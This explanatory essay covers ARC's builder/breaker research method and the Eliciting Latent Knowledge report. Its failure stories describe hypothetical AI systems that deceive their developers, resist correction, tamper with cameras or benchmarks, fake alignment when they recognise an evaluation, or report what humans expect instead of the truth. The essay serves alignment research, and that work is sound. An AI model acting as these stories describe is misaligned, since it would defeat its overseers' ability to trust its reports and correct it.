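# How the Alignment Research Center's theory group selects and trains researchers by having them propose and break algorithms

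## The theory group and the skill it needs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of AI alignment, which roughly means getting powerful AI systems to do what people intend. Its researchers use mostly mathematics and argument, with few experiments. One of them proposes an algorithm, somebody (often the same person) looks for a case in which it would fail, and then they repair the algorithm or drop it. As far as the published record shows, newcomers learn by joining in. The work requires mathematics and what researchers in many fields call taste, a sense of which ideas and objections are worth spending the next week on.

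### People and leadership

Paul Christiano announced ARC on 27 April 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry. He had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and earned a doctorate in statistical learning theory at Berkeley, according to his website. He was ARC's only member at first. By the end of the year, the research staff were Christiano and Mark Xu, and they invited applications for one or two more positions in *ARC is hiring!*

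The team grew slowly. In mid-2023, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, it had three permanent members (Christiano, Xu and Jacob Hilton) and zero to three temporary ones. It was then called ARC Theory to distinguish it from an evaluations team in the same organisation. The evaluations team is now a separate organisation, METR, and the theory team is just called ARC.

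Christiano has since left for government and come back. On 16 April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Hilton, who has a doctorate in set theory and had also worked at OpenAI, led ARC before Christiano's return. An undated profile from MATS, a programme that places newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, lists him as executive director (*Jacob Hilton*). In 2026 Christiano became executive director again and Hilton stayed on as VP of research. Announcing the change in *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano said he planned to spend most of the following six months on the research agenda and expected the group to grow quickly. On 9 September he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit (Christiano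 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still described him as head of ARC when introducing their interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026).

The Alignment Research Center's staff page now lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. The same five are listed as mentors on MATS's page *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, where the group offers to supervise MATS participants. Lecomte comes from computational complexity and Winer from statistical physics, while Wu worked on other mathematical approaches to understanding networks. Because the group is so small, almost any claim about how ARC trains researchers is about the habits of a few mentors, and probably Christiano's in particular.

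### What "aligned" and "algorithm" mean

Developers make a modern AI model by training a neural network rather than writing its rules by hand. A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and training repeatedly changes the weights slightly so that the network's outputs score better on some measure. The resulting model often works very well, but its developers can't tell from the weights how it works or what it will do in situations unlike those in training. Aligning such a model means training it to be helpful and honest towards its users and not to manipulate or deceive them, a goal ARC calls intent alignment.

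Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that a penalty can teach a model to avoid penalties. This is a problem for the obvious approach of rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour. If a developer punishes only the cheating that somebody notices, training may produce a model that cheats less noticeably.

In ordinary computing, an algorithm is a step-by-step recipe. ARC's researchers have used the word for two different things. In the early years it usually meant a way of training a model: which data to use, which outputs to reward, which checks to add. The goal in 2023 was a training objective that would encourage a system to report honestly what it internally represents about the world, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Lately the word more often means a method that takes a network's weights and a description of its inputs and returns a numerical estimate, such as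 how often the network will do something catastrophic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026), in which Winer writes for himself and not for the organisation, describes how developers would use this estimate in training, adjusting the model until the estimated rate of catastrophe was acceptably small.

A proposal counts as an algorithm only if it is definite enough for a second person to work out what it would do in a given case. "Train the model on answers that human checkers approve" is definite enough, because one can immediately describe a situation in which the checkers approve a false answer, which gives people a specific problem to discuss. "Make the model care about people" is too vague, because it doesn't specify what to do in any case.

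### The worst-case standard

ARC judges algorithms by an unusually strict rule that it inherited from Christiano. In *My research methodology*, he calls a model egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He aims to find algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how they would produce such a model. The algorithms must also be competitive, which means roughly that developers who adopt one don't fall far behind those who don't.

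An engineer would normally accept an algorithm if the total probability of the cases in which it fails is small enough. Under the worst-case standard, the algorithm has to succeed in every plausible case, where a case is one complete way the facts might turn out about what neural networks learn, how they behave on new inputs, and how they change as they grow. A story in which the algorithm fails therefore rules it out even if the story has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming true. A story that contradicts something researchers already know does not rule it out, so the standard depends heavily on what counts as plausible, and no formula settles that.

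The standard is this strict because most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment work only if certain facts about neural networks hold, and those facts are uncertain, especially for systems that don't exist yet. Christiano therefore looks for an algorithm that works however the facts turn out. In its 2021 hiring post, ARC likewise sought strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the models worked internally. A theorist with this aim can start now, without waiting for experiments to settle those facts.

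A worst-case researcher discards a method that works in 95% of plausible worlds, even though it would be very valuable. Christiano concedes that this bar is much higher than the usual one. He more recently put the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. He explained to a commenter that "break down" means developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. So by his estimate, existing methods can probably scale in principle, and the danger in those worlds is that developers apply them badly. In the same exchange, Christiano calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

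He defends ARC as a backup for the other worlds, and the most promising single one he knows of. He gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. The group can reject algorithms over unlikely failures and still be unlikely to succeed itself, because its standard determines which algorithms it keeps and doesn't guarantee that it will find one. The standard also makes more sense for five people than for a whole field, since plenty of others are working on the likelier cases.

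### Counterexamples in place of experiments

A counterexample is a specific case in which a proposed algorithm does something its designer does not want. It can be a full mathematical construction or an informal story, as long as it is definite enough to argue about.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist's account of two weeks as a guest there, contains a proposal simple enough to show how this works. Suppose testers run a model on a great many random inputs and conclude that it misbehaves on fewer than one in a million (10⁻⁶). Billions of people may use the model for years, so that isn't good enough. One might want a bound nearer 10⁻³⁰, and nobody can run that many tests. The alternative is to understand the model. Perhaps an analysis shows that catastrophe requires three conditions, A, B and C, that each has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, and that one can reasonably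 treat them as independent. Multiplying gives

10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰.

A researcher could break this proposal by imagining a model in which one hidden trigger switches on all three conditions together. Each condition still has a probability of up to 10⁻¹⁰, as in the analysis, but so does the catastrophe, so the estimate is too low by a factor of up to 10²⁰. The researcher can learn this without building the model, and can also see that the mistake was assuming the conditions are independent. The next proposal will need some way of finding common causes.

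Winer gives a cruder example of the same mistake, which he presents as an extremely bad idea. The idea is to check a network's neurons (its small units) one at a time and, since no single neuron can be deceptive, conclude that the network isn't deceptive either. This fails because deception, like any other thinking a network does, comes from how the parts interact. Winer concludes that future algorithms should break a network into pieces that are each simple and can't jointly produce deception.

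In most of machine learning, a researcher can test an idea by running an experiment and have a score by the next morning. ARC can do this for some of its work by comparing an estimate for a small network with the result of running the network many times, and a few of the projects on the MATS page involve such checks. But the systems that worry ARC most are more capable than any that exist, and a good test result from one of them might mean little. Christiano writes that current models already recognise that they are under evaluation, and a model that wanted above all to be widely deployed would do whatever it took to look aligned.

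Counterexamples are a decent substitute for experiments because they come quickly and other people can check them. A good counterexample refutes an algorithm, but a month without one may mean either that the algorithm is sound or that nobody has thought of the right case. When the counterexample is a story, two competent people can also disagree about whether it is plausible, a disagreement that an experiment would usually settle.

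### Research taste

Research taste is judgement about which problems, ideas and objections deserve time, used before there is proof either way. Every field needs some, and fields where bad choices take longer to discover need more. *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* distinguishes alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments, formal methods or both from the rest, which it calls conceptual alignment research. The essay considers conceptual research harder to evaluate, and therefore harder to hand over to AI systems. Much of ARC's work has been conceptual, at least until someone states the question mathematically.

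Researchers use taste to spot the flaw that matters in a proposal and then to decide whether the idea is worth repairing. With the argument about A, B and C, that means letting a dozen minor quibbles go and stopping at the word "independent". Taste is easy to confuse with speed at solving problems, and it also differs from knowledge of the field. A person with speed and knowledge can still spend a year on a problem that doesn't matter. Asked for the largest possible error in the argument, a quick mathematician would find the factor of 10²⁰ within a minute. A well-read engineer would remember that people who assess the risk of nuclear accidents have long had to worry about several safeguards failing from one cause.

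ARC's priorities show how little evidence researchers may have when choosing what to work on. One of the group's older hopes is mechanistic anomaly detection, a tool that would detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Winer reports that nobody has managed to state this hope as a well-defined conjecture. He says many of his colleagues are still optimistic about it, but the group has mostly set it aside to work on understanding why models perform well. That may be the right choice, but there is no theorem or measurement to confirm it.

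It can take years to learn whether such judgments were right. In 2016 Christiano wrote an essay on aligning AI built with roughly the methods of the day. When he reread it in 2026, he thought its picture of the technology had held up well, but that it had put too much weight on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding, which he now thinks should make up the large majority of alignment work. This feedback came after ten years and was still his own opinion. ARC may get feedback sooner on its current bet, which Christiano describes as specific and falsifiable. He thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance the group will find out within six to twelve months.

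### What the public record holds

What outsiders know about how ARC chooses and trains people comes from a few kinds of documents, and some are better than others for a given purpose.

| Kind of source | Examples | Good evidence of | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by staff | *My research methodology*; Winer | How a researcher describes the method and the reasons for it | One person's view, tidier than the work itself |
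| Hiring posts | Alignment Research Center, 2021; Alignment Research Center, 2023; the current page of the Alignment Research Center | What ARC wanted and offered at a given date | Advertisements; they don't show how ARC chose between applicants |
| Forum replies | Christiano's answers under *Returning to ARC* | How he meets an objection, and what he concedes | Few exchanges, mostly with the founder |
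| Mentoring page | MATS | The supervision a newcomer can expect | Terms on offer, with no record of what happened |
| Visitor's account | *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* | What the days look like to an outsider | One guest, two weeks, at a staff member's invitation |

The visitor's account is the only one here by somebody outside the group. It is warm and ends by encouraging readers to apply. The visitor found the problems astonishingly concrete and enjoyed arguing about them at a whiteboard. But the account bears less on taste than one might hope, because choosing the problems was the part that required taste, and ARC's staff had already picked ones to suit a physicist.

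ARC appears to have published no curriculum, reading list, or sequence of exercises, and no account of what a researcher should be able to do after a month or a year. It also seems to have published no data on how many people have come through on temporary appointments, how many stayed, or whether those who left chose better problems afterwards. The closest figure is a forecast from 2023, when ARC said it expected to invite around half of its visiting researchers to join full-time. Even a count of who stayed wouldn't show whether ARC had taught these people their judgement or had picked people who already had it.

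## How an algorithm is proposed, broken and replaced

Christiano described his routine for proposing and breaking algorithms in his 2021 essay *My research methodology*, where he does both himself. ARC later named the two roles builder and breaker. The builder proposes an algorithm, and the breaker describes a case in which it fails. ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge presents their exchange as a dialogue.

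The breaker usually produces a failure story, a plausible sequence of events in which the method leads to disaster. A story can also rule out an algorithm by showing that it wouldn't be competitive.

### Choosing the next move

Christiano keeps a stock of possible algorithms and a stock of failure stories, and his next move depends on what is missing.

| Where things stand | What the researcher does |
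|---|---|
| Nobody has a failure story for some class of algorithms | Tries to tell one that sinks the whole class |
| No story comes to mind, and the algorithm is still vague | Fills in the algorithm's details, which makes it easier to break |
| The algorithm is precise and still nobody can break it | Implements it and sees how it works in practice |
| Every known algorithm looks doomed | Designs a new one around the existing failure stories |
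| Every algorithm looks doomed and no new idea comes | Fills in the failure stories, in case one contradicts itself or known facts |
| Failure stories pile up and there is still no new algorithm | Tries to merge them into a general account of why alignment may be impossible |

Christiano counts it as success if a precise algorithm survives every failure story anyone can think of, since it means little if a vague one survives. He also counts it as success if the failure stories combine into an account of why alignment may be impossible. That account would probably centre on a hard case, a simple situation in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. Other researchers could learn from it which facts about the world a working method has to rely on.

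The riskiest move in the table is re-examining the failure stories when no new idea comes, because the researcher can end up loosening the test. If a story violates some reasonable assumption about the world, Christiano may adopt the assumption and throw out every story that violates it. For example, he has adopted the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can gain influence about as effectively as anyone with unaligned AI. Someone who has been stuck for months has an obvious motive to adopt another assumption. But one commenter thought the field was far too reluctant to add assumptions, and asked whether he could assume that a certain disastrous misprediction was very unlikely. Nobody in the thread answered him, but under the worst-case standard the answer should presumably be no, because an unlikely story still counts.

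In December 2021 Christiano described the routine in more detail to the podcaster Daniel Filan. He would imagine a situation in which an AI kills everyone despite all existing techniques, reduce it to the simplest version with the same outcome, and then design an algorithm for that situation alone. In principle he would next look for a single algorithm that handled all his cases so far, but he called this mostly a formality at that stage and normally just looked for a new case. Some rounds were slow, and he had spent the previous three months on one case.

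He also told Filan that a written failure story usually includes a few lines of pseudocode (a program sketched in no particular language) for what the network might be computing, and a simple invented world with its own laws of physics. The pseudocode may contain question marks, as long as it looks as if somebody could fill them in. The story also needs an assumption about training that fits what researchers know, for instance that training finds the simplest program that reaches a given score. The builder usually answers with an objective, a quantity for training to minimise, and the two of them can then ask whether minimising it in the invented world would produce the good program or the bad one.

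### From human ratings to a reference manual

The essay works through three rounds of the loop. Christiano starts with a simple way to build a useful AI, without special precautions. Developers train the AI to predict what its cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan whose video they would rate highest.

He breaks this by supposing that the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans will then give the AI influence in ways the raters can't see. The AI can use it to tamper with the cameras, and a faked video can look better than a video of any real future.

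The builder's next idea is to give the raters AI assistants who point out what they missed. Iterated amplification and debate, two methods Christiano had worked on, are versions of this. Both depend on people and assistants splitting a hard judgement into pieces small enough to handle, but some knowledge can't be reached that way. Christiano's example to Filan was the height of the Eiffel Tower, which somebody has to go and look at to find out. A trained network has absorbed a vast number of facts like this from more data than the assistants could work through again, so they can't check a prediction about, for example, what code is running on a computer that the cameras don't show. Developers who refuse to use such predictions fall behind their competitors, but using them brings back the risk of faked videos.

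The third algorithm, imitative generalization, tries to get that absorbed knowledge into a form people can use. Christiano explained it to Filan as a search for a reference manual. Ordinary training adjusts a network until the network predicts the video well. Here, training adjusts a manual until *people who trust the manual* predict the video well. The manual must also look plausible to them. Roughly, training looks for the manual M with the highest value of

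score(M) = log P(M) + log P(data | M),

where P(M) is how plausible people find the manual and P(data | M) is the probability that people using it assign to what the cameras actually recorded. If this works, people can use the same manual to find out whether somebody is tampering with the cameras.

To break it, Christiano imagines that the best manual describes the world entirely in terms of atoms. It predicts everything by simulating them, and it includes a recipe for reading the recorded video straight off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. Now consider adding a chapter, F, that explains which clumps of atoms are people and what they are doing. The readers badly need this chapter. But it doesn't improve their predictions of the video, so the second term of the score stays the same. The first term falls, because every further claim makes a manual less likely to be true as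 a whole:

log P(M + F) < log P(M).

If the chapter lowers the manual's plausibility by 20 points, the manual without it scores 20 points higher, so the search selects that one. People can use it to predict every pixel, but not to find out whether anyone is still alive.

Christiano then had to decide whether this could really happen. At first he concluded that it couldn't, because the computer that runs the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate. It would have to keep track of all its own atoms, including the ones doing the tracking, and no computer can do that in full detail. The story contradicted itself, so he could reject it under his own rules.

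But the contradiction came from a detail that the argument didn't need. Christiano changed the story so that the AI reasons about some parts of the world only roughly, as any real AI must, but still uses concepts that are lower-level than people's or simply alien to them. The AI no longer has to simulate itself, and the chapter that would translate its concepts into human ones still reduces plausibility without improving any prediction. He concluded that this version could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

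One commenter was confused by the example, because surely people would notice that the manual didn't let them predict the things they cared about, and would send the AI back to search again. Nobody replied in the thread, but Christiano's interview with Filan contains part of an answer. An AI that models the world as atoms can still talk about people and happiness, because it can predict what people on camera will say. So the manual's failure may be hard to notice. Even if people do notice it, the useless manual still has the better score. The builder would have to change the score to reward explanation, and the breaker would then attack the new score.

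By the time of the interview, Christiano had also found a simpler problem with the manual. If the manual is text, writing down what a network with a billion weights knows may take a billion numbers, and searching for a text that long is much harder than training the network. He had by then spent three to six months on the mismatch between the AI's concepts and people's, which became the subject of ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge.

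### Testing a story by adding detail

The breaker's work needs checking as much as the builder's, and Christiano checks it by making the story more concrete. In the story about cameras, he asks exactly how the AI fools the raters. Perhaps it changes some configuration files so that they open a security hole nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. He also asks what the AI would gain. If its job was to design a computing cluster, it could corrupt the benchmarks that measure how fast the cluster runs. He might also spell out the training, for example by specifying that 10% of the budget goes to human ratings of the current planner's output. Each added detail could show that the story is inconsistent, or that it implies something about the world that one would rather rule out by assumption.

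Stories about how an algorithm could fail become stranger as they become more concrete, because nobody can describe a future AI both completely and realistically. Christiano doesn't reject a story for being strange unless it contradicts some clear assumption about reality. In that case, he wants the objector to state the assumption and explain why the unrealistic part means the failure doesn't count against the algorithm.

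In the comments he describes starting from the bare claim that the algorithm runs and then kills you. He first says what kind of model training has produced, which has to behave well during training and plausibly turn lethal afterwards. Then he tries to refute his own story by finding a different model that does even better in training, or that training would reach more easily, since training would then have produced that model instead. If he finds one, he goes back and tries another version of the story. Otherwise he adds more detail.

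### How plausible is plausible enough

At some point the breaker has to stop and hand over to the builder. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who then summarised the field's papers for a newsletter, liked the method but asked how Christiano knew when a failure story was compelling enough to go back to looking for algorithms. Christiano answered that his bar was pretty low, because a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible".

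Shah pointed out that with a bar that low, one could break any algorithm. Designers can't consider every circumstance, so one can always say that the model learned a rule of thumb that works in all the circumstances they considered and fails when another comes up. If that story counted as a break, no algorithm would survive.

Christiano said that he basically starts there, but then wants to know what about the rule and the circumstance leads the model to kill you. He can't specify a billion parameters one at a time, so he pushes for more detail a limited number of times, along whichever lines look most likely to expose a problem, and accepts the story if he finds none. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah replied that he didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions yet. This is one person's remark, but Shah was an experienced researcher who had read the rules and could question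 their author, so it suggests that a newcomer won't learn where to stop from the essay alone.

Christiano doesn't draw a firm line between implausible and impossible failure stories either. When another commenter asked about this, he said it was fine if the best remaining failure story became less and less believable over time, until it was completely implausible.

Despite the low bar, Christiano himself was also slow to abandon an algorithm. Shah recalled that around 2016 people were already objecting to iterated amplification with the hard case of translating between two languages using helpers who each know only one. Shah thought Christiano's later argument against amplification was mostly a clearer and more general version of that objection. Christiano replied that until mid-2017 he had thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes, and that by early 2018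 he thought it needed fundamental extra ingredients. In between he had moved to more applied work. He also hadn't yet worked out exactly what an algorithm needed to do to be safe, and too many parts were possibly broken for him to give each the attention it deserved. The bar determines whether an objection counts once somebody has examined it, but deciding which objections to examine is a matter of taste, and in this case it took about two years.

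### Speed, and the odds of success

Christiano expects this strict standard to make research faster. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it would behave in practice. The algorithm also has to work even in simple or extreme toy cases, so he can spend much of his time on those, where reasoning is easier.

A comment under the essay gives the logic in symbols. The researcher wants to establish that

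∃x ∀y P(x, y),

meaning that there is an algorithm x such that, for every plausible world y, x is safe in y. It is hard to search for an x while checking infinitely many worlds. The loop avoids this by keeping a short list of the worlds that have caused trouble so far. The builder looks for an algorithm that is safe in every world on the list. The breaker looks for one more world in which that algorithm fails, and adds it to the list. Computer scientists use the same trick, called counterexample-guided synthesis, to generate programs automatically. But an automatic breaker can sometimes prove that no counterexamples are left, which a person telling stories can't.

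Another commenter doubted the speed claim for a similar reason. Accepting an algorithm requires knowing that *no* plausible story breaks it, which seems to require understanding its behaviour after all. Christiano replied that researchers can iterate quickly until they reach an algorithm for which failure stories are hard to find, and that they were a long way from that. Most of the work for the time being was therefore rejecting algorithms, which can be done quickly.

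The price is that success gets harder. If f(x, y) measures how well algorithm x does in world y, then

minᵧ f(x, y) ≤ averageᵧ f(x, y),

so an algorithm that is good enough in the worst world is good enough on average, and the reverse doesn't hold. This point comes up in the comments on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay about the different reasons people have for assuming the worst. A commenter who had written his doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions went further and argued that in machine learning they usually make a problem impossible. If the world can be anything at all, past data tells you nothing about the future, and no method can promise good predictions. Someone answered that it depends on the goal. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but one can sensibly ask a learner not to do much worse than the best strategy available in hindsight. Asking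 a robot not to murder you on purpose is hopefully a goal of that kind. "Hopefully" is about right, since nobody has shown that it is.

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm that nobody can break at 25–50%. He had watched his own ideas progress over ten years, and he thought theoretical problems had a good record of ending in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one. He also had a strong intuition that people who knew what they were doing could avoid egregious misalignment. One commenter found this intuition bizarre, arguing that optimising almost anything produces misalignment by default and that nobody could yet write code that avoids it. Christiano compared misalignment to a compressed file secretly logging your keystrokes when you open it. That also happens by default if nobody takes precautions against malicious files, yet one feels that correctly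 written software should be able to prevent it.

Christiano described his reasons as a soup of optimistic intuitions, which don't support a very precise estimate. He told Filan that the odds were about 50-50 and that by the end of 2022 he would pretty much know if the theoretical work was going nowhere. In 2026 Winer still describes ARC's method for aligning a powerful AI as a hoped-for pipeline with several parts missing. That doesn't refute the 2021 estimate, which had no deadline. Christiano's current 10% for ARC is an estimate of something else, so the two numbers don't show that his confidence has fallen.

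### The comparison with early cryptography

Theoretical computer scientists also design algorithms for the worst case, but their worst case is a definite object, such as a particular graph (a set of points joined by lines) on which the algorithm runs slowly. Christiano admits that a plausible story about a misaligned AI is much less precise. His best precedent for working this way is the beginning of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. They gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security, which roughly requires that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper no practical help in learning anything about its contents.

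Christiano thinks graphs and stories differ less in practice than they seem to. A theorist often starts with something vague, such as a graph made of two dense clusters with two lines between them, and sees how an algorithm would fail on it without drawing it. Theorists can do this because they have made vague cases precise many times and know roughly how it goes. Christiano believes people learn to tell failure stories in the same way, though the essay offers little more than this as a theory of training. But a theorist can always settle an argument by writing out the graph, which nobody can do for a story about the world. Christiano concedes that the theorist's sense of what counts as a hard case is better grounded.

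The analogy made Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on cryptography, more pessimistic, and he asked Christiano why it hadn't done the same to him. Real systems with security proofs have turned out to be insecure. Christiano replied that a theorist could usually describe, with little effort, the attacks that a proof didn't cover, but people who build systems don't normally care enough about security to deal with them. He conceded that he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where careful analyses had gone wrong in subtle ways.

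The comparison shows that a field can begin with informal stories and end up with exact definitions, but not that alignment will, and it's hard to count the fields that never got past the stories. Dai's point also applies once a field has exact definitions, because a proof rules out only the attacks that its definition describes. If developers ignore the other attacks in cryptography because they have other priorities, AI developers might do the same.

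### Imaginary models and missing experiments

Many people who hear these failure stories object that no real network simulates physics atom by atom or derives facts from a list of axioms. Christiano agreed that real networks would be messier, but he expected capable ones to contain steps that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling. He doubted that a method which fails on a simple version of such reasoning would work on a complicated one, and he hadn't seen any alignment method that worked *because* a model was complicated. He thought it more likely that a method would handle simple models and fail on complex ones, in which case the loop would start with the simple models and move on to the complex ones.

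This is a good reason to try simple cases first, but a weaker reason to discard every method that fails on them, because a method might rely on some regularity that real networks have and invented ones lack. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. That drawback should seem very serious to anyone who thinks real networks have a lot of helpful structure.

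The other common objection is that nobody can produce a working alignment method on paper. Christiano's reply succeeds, largely because he never claimed otherwise and mostly agrees. He doesn't expect a proof of safety, only convincing arguments and some years of failing to find a plausible story of how the method would fail. Even a very good algorithm would need measurements, for example of whether it multiplies the cost of training by 1.01 or by 101, and he expects the practical work to be orders of magnitude larger than the theory. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted people to do both in parallel.

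A harder version of the objection concerns the years before there is an algorithm to test. In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay that applies the loop outside ARC, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout complained that the loop pushes people to treat each speculative danger as settled. A breaker says that a model *might* learn to manipulate its own feedback, and the builder abandons ordinary training for something more convoluted. After a few rounds they can end up far from the most promising solutions. He would rather run experiments to find out which training settings make the danger real. The essay's author answered that the builder can always test an assumption, but admitted to a bias against doing so, since results from today's models may not carry over to much more capable ones. TurnTrout then accepted that he was criticising the loop as he remembered people practising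 it. The worst-case standard, though, comes closer to requiring the habit he describes, because it counts a danger until somebody rules it out.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to AI from mathematics, made a related criticism in the comments on Hilton's *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* (2024). He argued that even very mathematical sciences have rarely advanced by patching an ambitious theory whenever somebody finds a problem. Physicists, he said, found some of their deepest mathematics by noticing surprising regularities across certain real systems and building on them. Hilton had already called Vaintrob's opening comment probably the best critique of the agenda he had read, and conceded that ARC had focused too much on one narrow version of its idea. According to Hilton's overview, ARC runs experiments mostly to generate and probe theoretical ideas.

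## A published example: the guarded diamond

The fullest public example of the loop is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), in which Christiano, Cotra and Xu take nine proposals for solving one problem and try to break each one. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and the other two were ARC's whole research staff.

ARC used the report to introduce newcomers to its work. In the announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, it called the report the clearest way to understand its methodology and offered to answer questions in enough detail that readers could start doing the research themselves. When ARC advertised for researchers that winter, it also pointed applicants to the report and said it most wanted people excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples of this kind.

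### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

A diamond sits in a vault fitted with cameras and many anti-theft devices. The devices work together in ways too complicated for the owner to manage, so an AI operates them. Like the AI in Christiano's earlier story about cameras, it predicts the video that each possible sequence of actions would produce and picks the sequence whose video people would rate highest. The network that makes these predictions is called the predictor.

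Here too, a good video doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers, describes a thief taping a photo of the diamond to the camera lens. The raters see a diamond and approve, so training pushes the AI towards letting this happen. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on that. It may stop working once the AI's plans are sophisticated enough, and they would rather not keep adding sensors to guard against the AI that is meant to protect the diamond.

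They would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is still in the room. To predict correctly what the camera will show after the photo goes up, the predictor presumably has to represent the photo going up somewhere in its calculation. The developers therefore attach a reporter, a second output that reads this calculation and answers questions in English. If it answers that the diamond is gone, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works. It is difficult to train the reporter to answer from what the predictor represents.

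"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives no formal definition of what a model "knows". Instead, the breaker has to describe a case in which the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it had what it needed to give a better one. A case in which the model correctly predicts every visible consequence of a theft but denies the theft would qualify. A case in which a thief swaps the diamond's atoms for new ones over many years would not be a good one, because people could argue about whether he had stolen anything.

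### Two reporters with the same score

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault. People can follow everything that happens, and any attempt to tamper with the camera is obvious. They answer questions about what they saw, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The builder hopes the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow. This is reasonable because the predictor already represents what is happening, and the reporter might only need to translate that into answers.

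To break the proposal, the breaker has to say how the predictor and the people work. In the test case, they use different Bayes nets to reason. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The people's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

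The builder can now describe the reporter that training is supposed to produce. This reporter, which the authors call the direct translator, would search the points in space for the diamond, check whether it is inside the vault, and answer accordingly. The breaker responds with a different reporter, the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

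Write z for everything the predictor has worked out, v for the video and a for the actions. Then

direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(v, a),

where T translates the predictor's variables into human ones and H is a person's reasoning from what they can see. The training labels came from people who watched the video, so they are H(v, a) by construction. And the builder deliberately chose cases in which people get the answer right, so T(z) matches the labels too.

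| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include the first two rows but not the third with a correct label, because the people writing the labels would be fooled too. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score, and the data doesn't determine which one training will produce. If the labels contain even one mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. The paper mostly assumes perfect labels anyway, since the proposal can fail even with them, and a method that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would probably tolerate a few errors.

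The breaker has shown only that training might produce the human simulator, but that is enough under the worst-case standard. The builder now needs either data on which the two reporters give different answers or some other way to make training produce the direct translator. The builder tries better data first.

### Labels from someone who knows the trick

In the second proposal, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. The operator then writes the labels, because an operator who has faked the camera feed knows that it's fake. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct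 translator gets it right.

The breaker replies with a better human simulator, which imitates a person with the same concepts as the observer but far more patience. That person would check all hundred weaknesses and find number 9. The simulator can follow any trick a human operator thinks of, because another human could understand it. It might still miss a trick that the predictor hasn't detected, but then the direct translator has nothing to translate and gets the answer wrong too, so the two reporters again perform equally well.

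The direct translator and the patient human simulator give different answers only after training. The AI might discover a fact about transistors, unknown to people, that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocent. The direct translator would report the corruption, but the patient human simulator wouldn't. No operator could have deliberately included such a case in the training data, because none knew about the effect. Having a cleverer person write the labels therefore isn't enough, so the builder next proposes extending what people understand.

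### Help from AI assistants

In the third proposal, AI assistants help people run experiments, weigh arguments and learn new concepts until the operators can use the transistor trick themselves. Nobody knows whether developers can train such assistants safely, but the authors assume, in the builder's favor, that they can and that the assistants honestly describe what they find.

The breaker can still object to the amount of computing required. The predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, which automatically adjusts a network's weights during training. People learn by changing their picture of the world in ways they understand. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to need the same amount of computing to reach the same knowledge. The paper compares AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds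 as it does. The second might take much more computing to train.

A competitive method can add only a little to the cost of training the predictor. In the breaker's test case, that budget runs out while the predictor still represents something that people don't understand. The bad reporter then imitates the best-informed people the budget could produce. It answers every training question correctly but fails when the AI uses the knowledge those people lack.

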